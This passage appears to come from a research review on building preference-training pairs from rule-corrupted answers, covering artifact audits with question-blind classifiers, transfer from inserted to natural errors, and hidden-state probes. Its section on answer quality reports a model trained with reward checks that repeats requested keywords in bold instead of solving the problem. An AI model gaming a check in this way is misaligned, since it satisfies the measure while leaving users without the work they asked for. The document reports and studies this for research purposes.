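In a sample of 108 answers, the checking functions never passed a bad one, so the chosen responses should be reliable. But 15 of the 42 answers they failed were compliant, so some labels were wrong. DeepSeek wrote the functions, and hand-written ones might do better. A builder who edits answers by rule also needs a correct function, because a faulty one can label a good answer as a violation.

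Pyatkin and colleagues also tested how the numeric limits in constraints affect learning, using reinforcement learning with the checking functions as the reward. Models scored lower on IFEval when the training limits didn't overlap with the test limits (20 to 40 sentences against 1 to 20, for example). Training on a wider range that included the test limits worked as well as training on the exact test range, and often better. Corruption rules should probably use a wide range of limits too.

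### Effects on general answer quality

Models that followed instructions better sometimes gave worse answers. Pyatkin and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised Tülu-3-8B's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One model, when asked to solve a problem about flower prices and use certain keywords, just repeated the keywords in bold.

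Adding a reward for general quality brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6. IFEval accuracy was still 86.1, but IFBench fell to 30, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

Training on preference pairs has done less damage in the experiments that measured it. MuSC raised LLaMA-3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.1 to 23.7, whereas training the model only to imitate the chosen answers lowered it to 10.0. MuSC hardly changed the model's scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. The reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained on reversed contexts predicted ordinary preferences about as well as before, with 77.2% accuracy on Chatbot Arena compared with 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues tested only instruction following.

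Pairs made by a minimal edit may carry their own risk. Both tea answers explain the method equally well, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to keep its explanations good while it learns to count words.

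## Tests of whether corrupted answers can be spotted without doing the task

A partial-input test for preference pairs uses a classifier trained on the responses without the question. The classifier scores each response separately, and the test measures the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Stricter versions give the classifier only shallow features, such as the length of a response or counts of short character sequences. The Shuffle Test is similar because its texts have no prompt.

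The result also shows how far a preference loss can fall without the question. Suppose a scorer ignores the question, ranks a share $a$ of the pairs correctly and always gives the same gap $m$ between the two scores. Its average loss is

$$a\log(1+e^{-m})+(1-a)\log(1+e^{m})$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=a$, where it equals $-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$. It can fall from 0.69 to 0.50 at 80% accuracy, and to 0.20 at 95% accuracy.

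A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but the trained model may not have used it. The clue may be a superficial trace of the corruption or a real error, such as a false equation. Comparing the classifier's score on full answers with its score on shallow features alone helps distinguish the two. A low score is weaker evidence that no shortcut exists, because a large language model may detect clues that a small classifier does not.

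### Labels that half the input gives away

The best-known results come from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the same baseline scored about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers' writing habits differed between labels. For example, "nobody" was a sign of contradiction, and so was "cat",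 probably because many premises described dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. Three of the ten datasets were generated automatically. On one of these, the classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result (80.6%) for models that also used the premise. On another, where a program replaced a pronoun with either the right or the wrong noun, it scored 49.95%, no better than chance. In that dataset the correct hypotheses are edited too, so signs of editing don't reveal the label.

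*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also label hypotheses without the premise when language models had written them.

Rule-made captions are the closest parallel to corrupted answers. In several tests, a model must choose between an image's real caption and a false one that a program made by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling them all. Some of the false captions are absurd, such as "The grass is eating the horse." *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried two models that were given only the captions, one that estimates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of them beat all 17 models that were also given the image. With shuffled captions from the COCO image collection, the grammar checker picked the original 74.3% of the time, compared with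 44.9% for the best model given the image.

### Whether a trained model takes the shortcut

A model can use the rest of the input even when a shortcut is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then took examples that a shallow model had labelled correctly and rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong.

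On 300 edited SNLI examples, the full model was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time when "neutral" became "follows". It did use the premise, though less reliably than one would expect from its 91% accuracy. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and concludes that some models rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

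Results for image captions are less reassuring. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with and without rule-made false captions. They tested both versions on captions made by the same rule and on SugarCrepe, their own test. ChatGPT wrote fluent false captions for SugarCrepe, and people removed any that happened to be true. The researchers then kept a subset on which neither of the two text-only models beat chance.

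| Rule used in training and testing | Rule-made captions | SugarCrepe captions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swap two words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit artifacts. ChatGPT's errors are of a somewhat different kind and the replacement test left less room for improvement, which might explain part of the difference. But scores on the two swap tests started at almost the same level, then rose 25.7 points on one and 5.4 on the other. CLIP's training compares images with captions, so the result may not carry over exactly to DPO on text.

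Xu and colleagues, whose work on missing solution steps was described earlier, ran the closest check for mathematics. They used reward models to pick the best of several sampled solutions, then repeated this with the question removed or replaced by one from another problem. The scores are averages over four tests.

| What the reward model received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
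|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Most of the benefit remained without the question, including 7.4 of the 10.4 points for the Llama model. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question and can contradict itself. The Llama model's gain disappeared when the question was mismatched, so the reward model did use the question when it had one. The wrong solutions here were natural errors, so some accuracy without the question is normal. Accuracy on rule-made negatives is therefore best compared with accuracy on sampled negatives for the same problems, as well as with chance (50%).

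### Learning the form of a solution

A model may also improve by learning what a solution should look like. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested this by applying supervised fine-tuning to a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on corrupted GSM8K solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Unlike preference training, the fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the corrupted solutions rather than avoid them.

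The corruption rules came from real mistakes. After a trial run, two of the researchers sorted 601 wrong solutions by type, and six types covered 93.5% of them: miscalculations, invented numbers, wrong operators, misplaced values, extra steps and forgotten steps. A program using regular expressions (text-search patterns) inserted one of these errors and recalculated everything after it, including the final answer. It worked on 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions. The rest skipped or implied a step, which broke the chain of numbers the program had to follow.

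Misra and colleagues made 361 versions of the data by varying the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the final answer matched the steps. They also built three-line "form-only" examples, some with wrong sums such as "655 + 115 = 26". The reinforcement learning used correct GSM8K answers throughout. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

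| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight form-only examples, correct sums | not given | 60.93% |
| Eight form-only examples, wrong sums | not given | 69.30% |

Fine-tuning did teach the model the wrong content, since its accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Reinforcement learning then reversed the drop by rewarding right answers, while the model kept the layout it had learned. The wrong sums probably had no advantage in themselves, because the best result from larger sets of correct ones was 69.8%.

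Part of the benefit comes from better formatting. The model without fine-tuning formatted its solutions badly, and the scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and no other version beat it by 10 percentage points or more.

The experiment shows that a large gain on mathematics problems can follow from examples with no correct mathematics in them. It doesn't show that DPO teaches form, because both responses in a preference pair made by a small edit have the same form, and most of its effect cancels in the DPO loss. Before attributing a gain to the inserted errors, researchers should check how many of the newly correct answers are to problems where the model had previously failed to finish or format its answer.

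The six rules could also produce rejected responses, and some rules' errors would be much harder to spot than others. In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students also have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution calculates 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes and then 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in the class. The wrong-operator rule changes the second step to 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. Both equations in the corrupted solution are true, so a reader has to check them against the question to find the mistake. The miscalculation rule instead produced 10.41722 students with brown eyes, which is suspicious in any problem. The forgotten-step rule can leave "14=14", which is also easy to spot.

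### Incidental differences that change a model's answers

Yamamoto and Kawahara give a clear example of a model picking up such a difference. They paired a reference answer with the model's own answer and used no corruption rule. In the multiple-choice pairs, the chosen response averaged 61 words and the rejected one 135, and the rejected response was longer in 98% of pairs. A partial-input test that always picked the shorter response would have scored about 98%.

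Plain DPO then cut the model's average answer from 28 words to 15, mostly because the model gave fewer reasons. Its accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, fell from 56.21% to 54.64% by the end of training. At twice the learning rate, the average answer instead grew to 223 words, and more than a third of the answers had no readable choice of option.

Their correction, style-debiased DPO, reverses and reweights the pairs that differ only in style, as explained earlier.

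| Training, QuALITY | Best accuracy during training | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.21% | 28 words |
| Plain DPO | 56.01% | 15 words at the end |
| Plain DPO, factual pairs only | 56.13% | not given |
| DPO with equal token counts for both responses | 57.32% | 2 words |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17% | 200 words |

Dropping the style-only pairs didn't help, because the remaining pairs still differ in style. Correcting only for length recovered part of the gain. The best score for style-debiased DPO is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on the test questions. Over three runs, the best checkpoints averaged 58.55%, while the final checkpoints averaged 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the starting model.

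The evidence is much stronger on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Plain DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, and the corrected version raised it to 98.2%.

Style still influenced the model after the correction. Reversed pairs favour the longer response, and by the end of training on QuALITY the average answer had reached 382 words, with 14% of answers reaching the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara also had to leave the end token out of the loss, because the reversed pairs otherwise taught the model not to stop.

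### An audit for rule-made pairs

A brief search found no published audit that tested pairs made by corruption rules with a classifier that couldn't see the question. Audits of preference data mostly check quality or labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes scoring both responses in each pair with a separate reward model. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) recalculated 465 safety labels from explicit rules and reversed 65 of them. With corrupted answers, wrong labels are a smaller problem than traces left by the edit.

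*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It describes changing one feature of a response at a time, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, to measure how much preference models rely on that feature. This tests the trained model, whereas a partial-input test can find the problem before training.

An audit of rule-made pairs could go as follows:

1. Divide the data by problem, so that every copy of a solution is either in the classifier's training set or in its test set. Otherwise the classifier can simply memorise the originals.
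2. Train a classifier on length alone, and record where in the response each edit falls. Position can't identify the rejected response by itself, because the edit is at the same place in both. But if a rule always changes the last line, a model only has to learn what last lines normally look like.
3. Train a second classifier on short character sequences, which would pick up leading zeros, missing full stops and odd spacing.
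4. Train a language model on whole responses without the question, and another with it. The difference in accuracy shows how much the question adds. The discriminator in the student experiment on code was a check of this general kind, since it identified most mutants without running them.
5. Calculate how often the untrained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, given the question. If it nearly always does, the pairs mainly contain mistakes that the model already considers unlikely.
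6. Report every result separately for each rule, and repeat the question-blind test on sampled negatives for comparison.

The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. A test set has 1,000 pairs: 400 with random digits, 400 with a wrong operator whose result the program carried through to the end, and 200 with truncated answers.

| Invented example: chosen response ranked first | Random digits | Wrong operator | Truncation | All pairs |
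|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 50% | 52% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Short character sequences | 66% | 53% | 95% | 66.6% |
| Whole response, no question | 96% | 58% | 100% | 81.6% |
| Whole response and question | 98% | 84% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Probability under the untrained model | 97% | 70% | 35% | 73.8% |

The overall figure of 81.6% without the question combines three different situations. Length identifies every truncated answer, so those pairs need rebalancing before a model can learn anything about completeness from them. The untrained model's 35% is an effect of length rather than a preference for unfinished answers. A longer text tends to have a lower total probability because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

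The wrong-operator pairs are the most promising. Including the question raises accuracy from 58% to 84%, and a model that ignores the question can lower the loss only from 0.69 to 0.68. The 58% probably still reflects a real but weak trace of the corruption, because with 400 pairs the standard error around 50% is 2.5 points, which puts 58% 3.2 standard errors above chance.

The random-digit pairs are harder to judge because character sequences explain only 66%, and the jump to 96% could come from arithmetic or from a trace that short sequences don't capture. To test this, the builder could give the question-blind classifier true equations with random numbers, such as "31+48=79". If they score about as high as original steps, the classifier is probably using the arithmetic, but if they score as low as false equations, it is using something else.

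Filtering can remove a known shortcut, but it can also discard many of the pairs. To build SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues calculated how much higher each of two text-only models scored the true caption than the false one. They kept equal numbers of pairs with opposite gaps, so that neither model's score could predict the answer. In the invented example, the question-blind classifier gets only 16 of the 400 random-digit pairs wrong, so balancing them would leave at most 32 pairs, or 8%. Balancing would leave up to 336 of the wrong-operator pairs and none of the truncated ones.

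Keeping only the pairs that the classifier gets wrong would be a mistake. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction that contains "no" turns the word into a sign of the other two labels. Similarly, a model trained on a dataset that kept leading zeros only in chosen responses would learn to write them.

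## Tests of transfer from inserted errors to natural errors

Transfer tests evaluate the trained model on natural errors, whereas partial-input tests examine the training data. A model that has learned why the rejected answers were wrong should do well. One that relies on traces of the corruption, such as leading zeros or missing comments, should do badly because natural errors seldom have them.

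A model trained on inserted errors may score low on natural errors because natural errors are harder to spot. The most informative experiments therefore include a second model, trained on natural errors and tested in the same way. If the second model does well where the first fails, training on inserted errors probably caused the failure.

Most transfer tests so far have trained models to detect or correct errors, not to avoid them through DPO, so their results apply to preference training only by analogy.

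### Correcting injected and natural mistakes

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach small models to notice and fix their own mistakes. They borrowed the idea from self-driving car research, where engineers randomly shifted the camera's position during training to teach the driving model to steer back into its lane.

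The models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Every training example was a worked solution, and 80% of them had no wrong steps. In the other 20%, a program picked one to four steps at random and replaced each with a wrong version of the step, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct version. In one example, the wrong step gives 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, and the correction gives 96,252.

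The researchers trained the models with supervised fine-tuning. They computed the loss on the admission and the correction but not on the wrong step, so that the models would not learn to write mistakes. For comparison, they also trained a clean version of each model on correct solutions only.

The injected mistakes were based on those made by models trained on clean solutions. For multiplication, the program added or dropped a carry, changed one or two digits, or shifted the result by a random amount. For Sudoku, half of the wrong steps were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that could still have held more than one number.

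The multiplication rules could reproduce nearly all of the models' own mistakes that were tested. For each model, the researchers took 100 flawed solutions from the clean version, found the first wrong step in each and ran the injector there 10,000 times. It reproduced the exact mistake at least once for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 99.0% of gemma-3's and 96.0% of Llama-3.2's.

Wu and colleagues tested each trained model by cutting off a solution right after its first mistake and having the model continue. The mistake came from either the injector or the clean version of the same model. They counted the mistake as recognised if the model wrote the admission next, and as corrected if the step after that was right.

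| Model, task and measure | Injected mistakes | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku, recognised | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication, recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication, recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication, corrected | 99% | 40% |

Recognition collapsed in five of the six combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen2.5 on multiplication, but even there the model sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it. It repeated the original error in 25% of the cases it failed to correct. Sampling the continuations at random, instead of taking the most likely token each time, did not close the gap between injected and natural mistakes.

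Qwen2.5's drop from 94% to 8% on Sudoku is the most dramatic result, but gemma-3's result on multiplication is more informative because it avoids two weaknesses in the Sudoku result. The researchers measured coverage only for multiplication. The Sudoku test also counts a move as a mistake whenever the cell could have held another number, even if the model chose the right one, so some of the moves that Qwen2.5 let pass may have done no harm.

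### Why coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. A model makes its own mistakes at steps that are hard for it, whereas the injector chose steps at random. The coverage check could not reveal this difference because it ran the injector at the same steps where the models had gone wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much injected mistakes can differ from natural ones. The clean version of Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the multiplication problems, and a solution has seven steps (four products and three additions). If each failed solution contains one mistake, the model goes wrong at about one step in 90, so nearly 99% of the injected mistakes would have landed on steps that the model normally gets right.

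At such a step, a model can detect a mistake by comparing the step with what it would have written. If it assigns a probability of 0.97 to 96,252 and 0.01 to 106,252, it can detect an injected 106,252 by its low probability. On a harder sum, the model might assign 0.6 to a wrong result and 0.3 to the right one. If it then writes the wrong result, the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake, because that result is also the one with the highest probability. Wu and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it is consistent with the repeated mistakes, which they interpreted as a sign that the model still assigned the highest probability to the original step.

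Llama-3.2 needs a different explanation. Its clean version solved only 2% of the multiplication problems, which means many of the injected mistakes must have landed on steps that were hard for it. A model that can't do a calculation may also be unable to check it reliably. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly because checking a move is easier than finding one, but recognition of natural mistakes fell sharply there too.

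Preference pairs can have the same problem when an inserted error falls on a step where the model already strongly prefers the right answer. But DPO also directly lowers the probability of the wrong step, which Wu and colleagues left out of their loss. Their experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning on injected errors did not teach models to recognise natural ones, but it leaves open whether preference training on injected errors helps prevent mistakes.

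Making errors look realistic to people is an even weaker safeguard than coverage. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), which describes a method for generating bugs to train code-repair models, 11 people with Python experience tried to tell the generated bugs from real ones and were right only 55% of the time. A bug can look real to people even if the model in training would never write it at that point in the program. Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to insert more natural mistakes, but the models often announced the mistake or chose an implausible one.

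### Inserted bugs and a model's hidden states

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, ran a transfer test without changing the language model at all. They looked at its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes while processing a program, and searched for a direction along which correct and incorrect programs differ. Their more successful method subtracts one average from another:

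$$v=\bar h_{\text{correct}}-\bar h_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{incorrect}}$ are the average hidden states of the correct and incorrect programs. A new program's score is the projection of its hidden state onto $v$, so a higher score should mean the program is more likely to be correct.

The researchers made incorrect programs with 20 mutation operators. Their tool checked types first to avoid edits that would only cause a trivial crash. The tests detected errors in 27,928 of the altered programs for BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use libraries such as numpy, and in 4,566 for HumanEval.

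They then tested each direction in two ways. The first test used unseen solutions and their mutants. The second used four candidate programs for a task, one correct and three failed attempts by language models. Guessing would pick the correct candidate 25% of the time. The scores below are averages over four models with seven or eight billion parameters and over several ways of reading their hidden states.

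| Incorrect programs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench, unseen mutants | BigCodeBench, four candidates | HumanEval, unseen mutants | HumanEval, four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts by models | not tested | 56.7% | not tested | 52.8% |
| Mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| Mutants and rewritten mutants | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction found from mutants did worse than guessing on the four candidates. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. A model has a separate hidden state at each layer, and the best layer for mutants was not the best for candidates. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised the score to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Using every available mutant made by the same rule, instead of one per task, raised the score on unseen mutants to 85.9% but left the score on candidates at 19.1%.

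Transfer mostly worked on HumanEval, where using mutants instead of real failed attempts lowered the average score by only 5.2 points. Scores varied widely between models, from 37.8% for CodeLlama to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Transfer to BigCodeBench was poor even without mutants, with a score of 21.5% for a direction found from a separate set of tasks that language models had generated. Any mismatch in the data therefore seems to lower scores on BigCodeBench.

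To try to remove superficial clues, Ribeiro and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite each mutant without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and kept only the versions that failed in the same way as before. Adding these versions changed very little, which they take as evidence that the direction does not depend on surface features. But the correct program in each pair was still the untouched reference solution, so signs of rewriting could have marked a program as incorrect. A stronger control would rewrite the correct programs as well.

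Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. That seems right, although the direction behind the 56.7% may partly reflect who wrote each program, since the researchers found it by comparing reference solutions with failed attempts by models. This would have helped in the test if the correct candidates were also reference solutions. Mutants could not have provided the same help because they are copies of reference solutions.

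### Earlier tests on bugs and summaries

Researchers who build bug detectors met this problem several years earlier. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a classifier on Python functions in which a program had replaced one variable with another. It was nearly perfect on new bugs of that kind. On real bugs from GitHub, precision (the share of its warnings that were right) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs it found) by 56%. When they added enough correct code to match real projects, precision fell to 3%, mainly because buggy functions are so rare. Their main test set has 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones, so false alarms on about one correct function in 18 are enough to push precision that low. A second round of training, with 626 real bugs and many correct functions, raised precision from 3.4% to 64.8%, though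 recall fell from 35.4% to 13.7%. With inserted bugs instead of real ones in the second round, precision was 35.6% and recall 6.3%. But training on the real bugs alone produced a classifier that never reported a bug, so the inserted bugs did help.

Language models catch inserted bugs more easily than natural ones, even without training on inserted bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs written in Verilog, a circuit description language. For 42 designs, the benchmark includes both a real bug, mostly from a language model's failed attempt, and a mutant with one changed operator. In total, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). They rejected the correct designs about equally often in both conditions. Some of the drop in performance from inserted to natural bugs in a transfer test may therefore occur because natural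 bugs are harder to catch, regardless of what the model learned in training.

Detectors trained on inserted errors in summaries also did worse on natural errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on summaries in which a program had swapped names, numbers or pronouns or added a negation. The detectors scored over 90% on unseen corrupted summaries. On summaries written by models, they scored 72% to 77% for CNN/Daily Mail articles and 51% to 54% for XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries, where guessing gives 50%. The XSum errors were detectable, since a detector trained on 2,000 XSum summaries with errors marked by people reached 78.7%. But natural errors from a different source can be worse training data than inserted ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on the XSum errors scored only 55.9%, compared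 with 76.7% for one trained on swapped entities. Models trained on XSum tend to invent information, while those trained on CNN/Daily Mail more often confuse facts in the article.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, repeated the comparison with *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. The probes had to detect statements the source material did not support. To insert errors, people edited the news summaries, ChatGPT and people altered the facts behind the dialogue replies, and a program removed or replaced random facts about the restaurants. The table shows F1 scores.

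| Training errors → test errors | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted → inserted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Inserted → natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural → natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Natural → inserted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Best random guessing → natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The restaurant task is the closest to corruption by rule and has the worst transfer. A probe that was almost perfect on inserted errors did no better than random guessing on natural ones, although a probe trained on natural errors reached 0.90. Probes trained on natural errors did well on inserted ones in two of the three tasks.

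Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, show why the comparison with natural training data matters. They evaluated 22 ways of detecting false statements, including a probe trained on swapped entities, altered numbers and flipped negations. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote freely from source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on natural errors did no better, so the low scores don't show that the corruption rules were at fault.

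### Gains on natural problems

If training on inserted errors raises a model's score on ordinary test problems, that shows transfer, because the mistakes a model makes on those problems are its own, not inserted ones. Lahlou and colleagues found such gains with random digits, and Xu and colleagues found them with a model's edits to its own solutions. The next section covers process reward models trained with symbolic error injection, which raise the same question of transfer.

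Wu and colleagues also saw a gain on one task, Sudoku, where training with injected errors raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. That is more than four standard errors with 1,000 puzzles. Gemma-3 did not improve on Sudoku, and all three models gained less than five points on multiplication.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got clearer gains by inserting mistakes from the start of training. They used computer-generated word problems that resemble GSM8K but need only simple arithmetic. On these problems, a model's most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depends on. They inserted this mistake before up to half of the solution steps and followed it each time with the correct step. Models trained from scratch on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of text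 without mistakes. They seldom copied the mistakes, and within a reasonable range, raising the error rate in the training data improved accuracy.

Inserting a random later step of the solution as a fake mistake worked nearly as well as inserting a carefully designed one, even though a step moved earlier is sometimes correct. The fake mistakes taught the model not to skip ahead, which was its main weakness. This supports a point from the mathematics experiments, that an inserted error helps most when it resembles a mistake the model would otherwise make.

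The stage of training also mattered. LoRA, a method that updates only a small number of parameters, brought no significant improvement when a model that had already learned from correct solutions was trained further on solutions with corrected errors. Updating all the parameters did help, given enough data. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill that requires large changes to the model. Preference training usually comes late and changes a model less than pretraining does, so these gains may not carry over to it.

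Ye and colleagues also studied models trained only on correct solutions. A simple probe of the hidden states predicted with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to be calculated, but when the model had just chosen a quantity too early, the prediction was right only about 60% of the time. A model's errors occur when its internal representation of the problem is most likely to be wrong, so a probe that relies on that representation is likely to be wrong too. Any detector built on the model's own representations should therefore score lower on that model's natural errors than on inserted ones, even if the training data contains no artifacts, so a drop in a transfer test does not prove that the detector learned only traces of the rule.

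### How answering and detecting come apart

Inserted errors look bad in the detection results and fairly good in the accuracy results. These results are compatible because a model can improve at detection without improving in accuracy, or the reverse.

Qwen2.5 gave better answers on Sudoku without getting better at detecting mistakes. Its accuracy rose by about 10 points, but it recognised only 8% of natural mistakes. Repairing all of those would have added at most eight points, even if the clean version had failed every puzzle. At least part of the gain must therefore have another source, unless the model often corrected itself several steps later, which the test did not count. The model may have made fewer mistakes, which can happen when it assigns higher probability to moves it already favoured, even if it cannot tell that a finished move is wrong.

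A model can also recognise mistakes that it cannot correct. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%. Pham and colleagues' model for long-form writing showed a similar gap between telling instructions apart and following them.

Whether a model corrects a mistake can depend on where the mistake appears, even when the model has the knowledge to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same mistake either in the model's own response or in the user's message. In the paper's example, a model left a false answer to 1 + 1 uncorrected in its own response but pointed out the error when the user gave that answer.

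In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. For code with natural errors by language models, evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Such a critic is useful for finding mistakes in another model's work even if it writes no better code itself. A reward model also judges another model's work, so the transfer tests on detectors are more directly relevant to reward models than to DPO.

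### Measuring both in one model

DPO makes it possible to measure both skills in the same model, since the log-ratio that it trains can also serve as a score for any answer. An experiment on mathematics could work like this:

1. Sample many solutions to held-out problems from the starting model. For each wrong solution, find the first wrong step $w$, the text $c$ before it (including the question), and a correct next step $g$.
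2. Train copies of the model on the same problems and the same chosen responses. One copy gets rule-made negatives, another gets sampled negatives, and a control only imitates the chosen responses.
3. Measure how far each copy has moved towards the correct step:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(g\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(w\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid c)}$$

4. Calculate the same quantity for inserted errors in unseen solutions.
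5. Have each copy continue from $c$ and record how often it makes the original mistake again. Then have it solve new problems, and count its mistakes by type.

A positive $\Delta$ means that training made the correct step more likely relative to the mistake. Both steps follow the same text, so earlier differences can't affect the result. The correct step should come from one of the model's own successful attempts where possible, to avoid differences in style.

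The results are more informative together than individually. The table applies when $\Delta$ is clearly positive for inserted errors, and it compares the copy trained on rule-made negatives with the imitation control.

| $\Delta$ for natural errors | Accuracy on new problems | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The model learned something about mistakes that the rule did not make |
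| No different | Higher | The gain came from elsewhere, such as better formatting or more confidence in answers the model already favoured |
| Higher | No different | The model shifted towards correct steps, but too little to change what it writes |
| No different | No different | The model learned only the rule's own errors or their traces |

The experiment would not need to be large. With 1,000 natural errors, the standard error of a share near 50% is 1.6 points. A five-point drop in how often the model repeats its mistakes would therefore be just over two standard errors of the difference, even if the two sets of results were independent. Finding the first wrong step takes the most work, but Setlur and colleagues' method already does this without human labels.

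## Experiments that change the rule to remove its traces

If a model fails on natural errors because it relies on traces of the corruption rule, a rule that makes the same errors without the traces should improve results.

The comparison isolates the effect of removing the trace only if nothing else changes. Researchers who remove a trace often also choose subtler errors, use more kinds of edit or train on more data, and any of these could improve the results. Mixing in sampled negatives, as Xu and colleagues did for RISE, adds rejected responses without the trace, but every response that has the trace is still a rejected one.

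### Harmless edits as controls

Harmless edits to correct examples keep signs of editing from giving the label away, a control that Ribeiro and colleagues left out.

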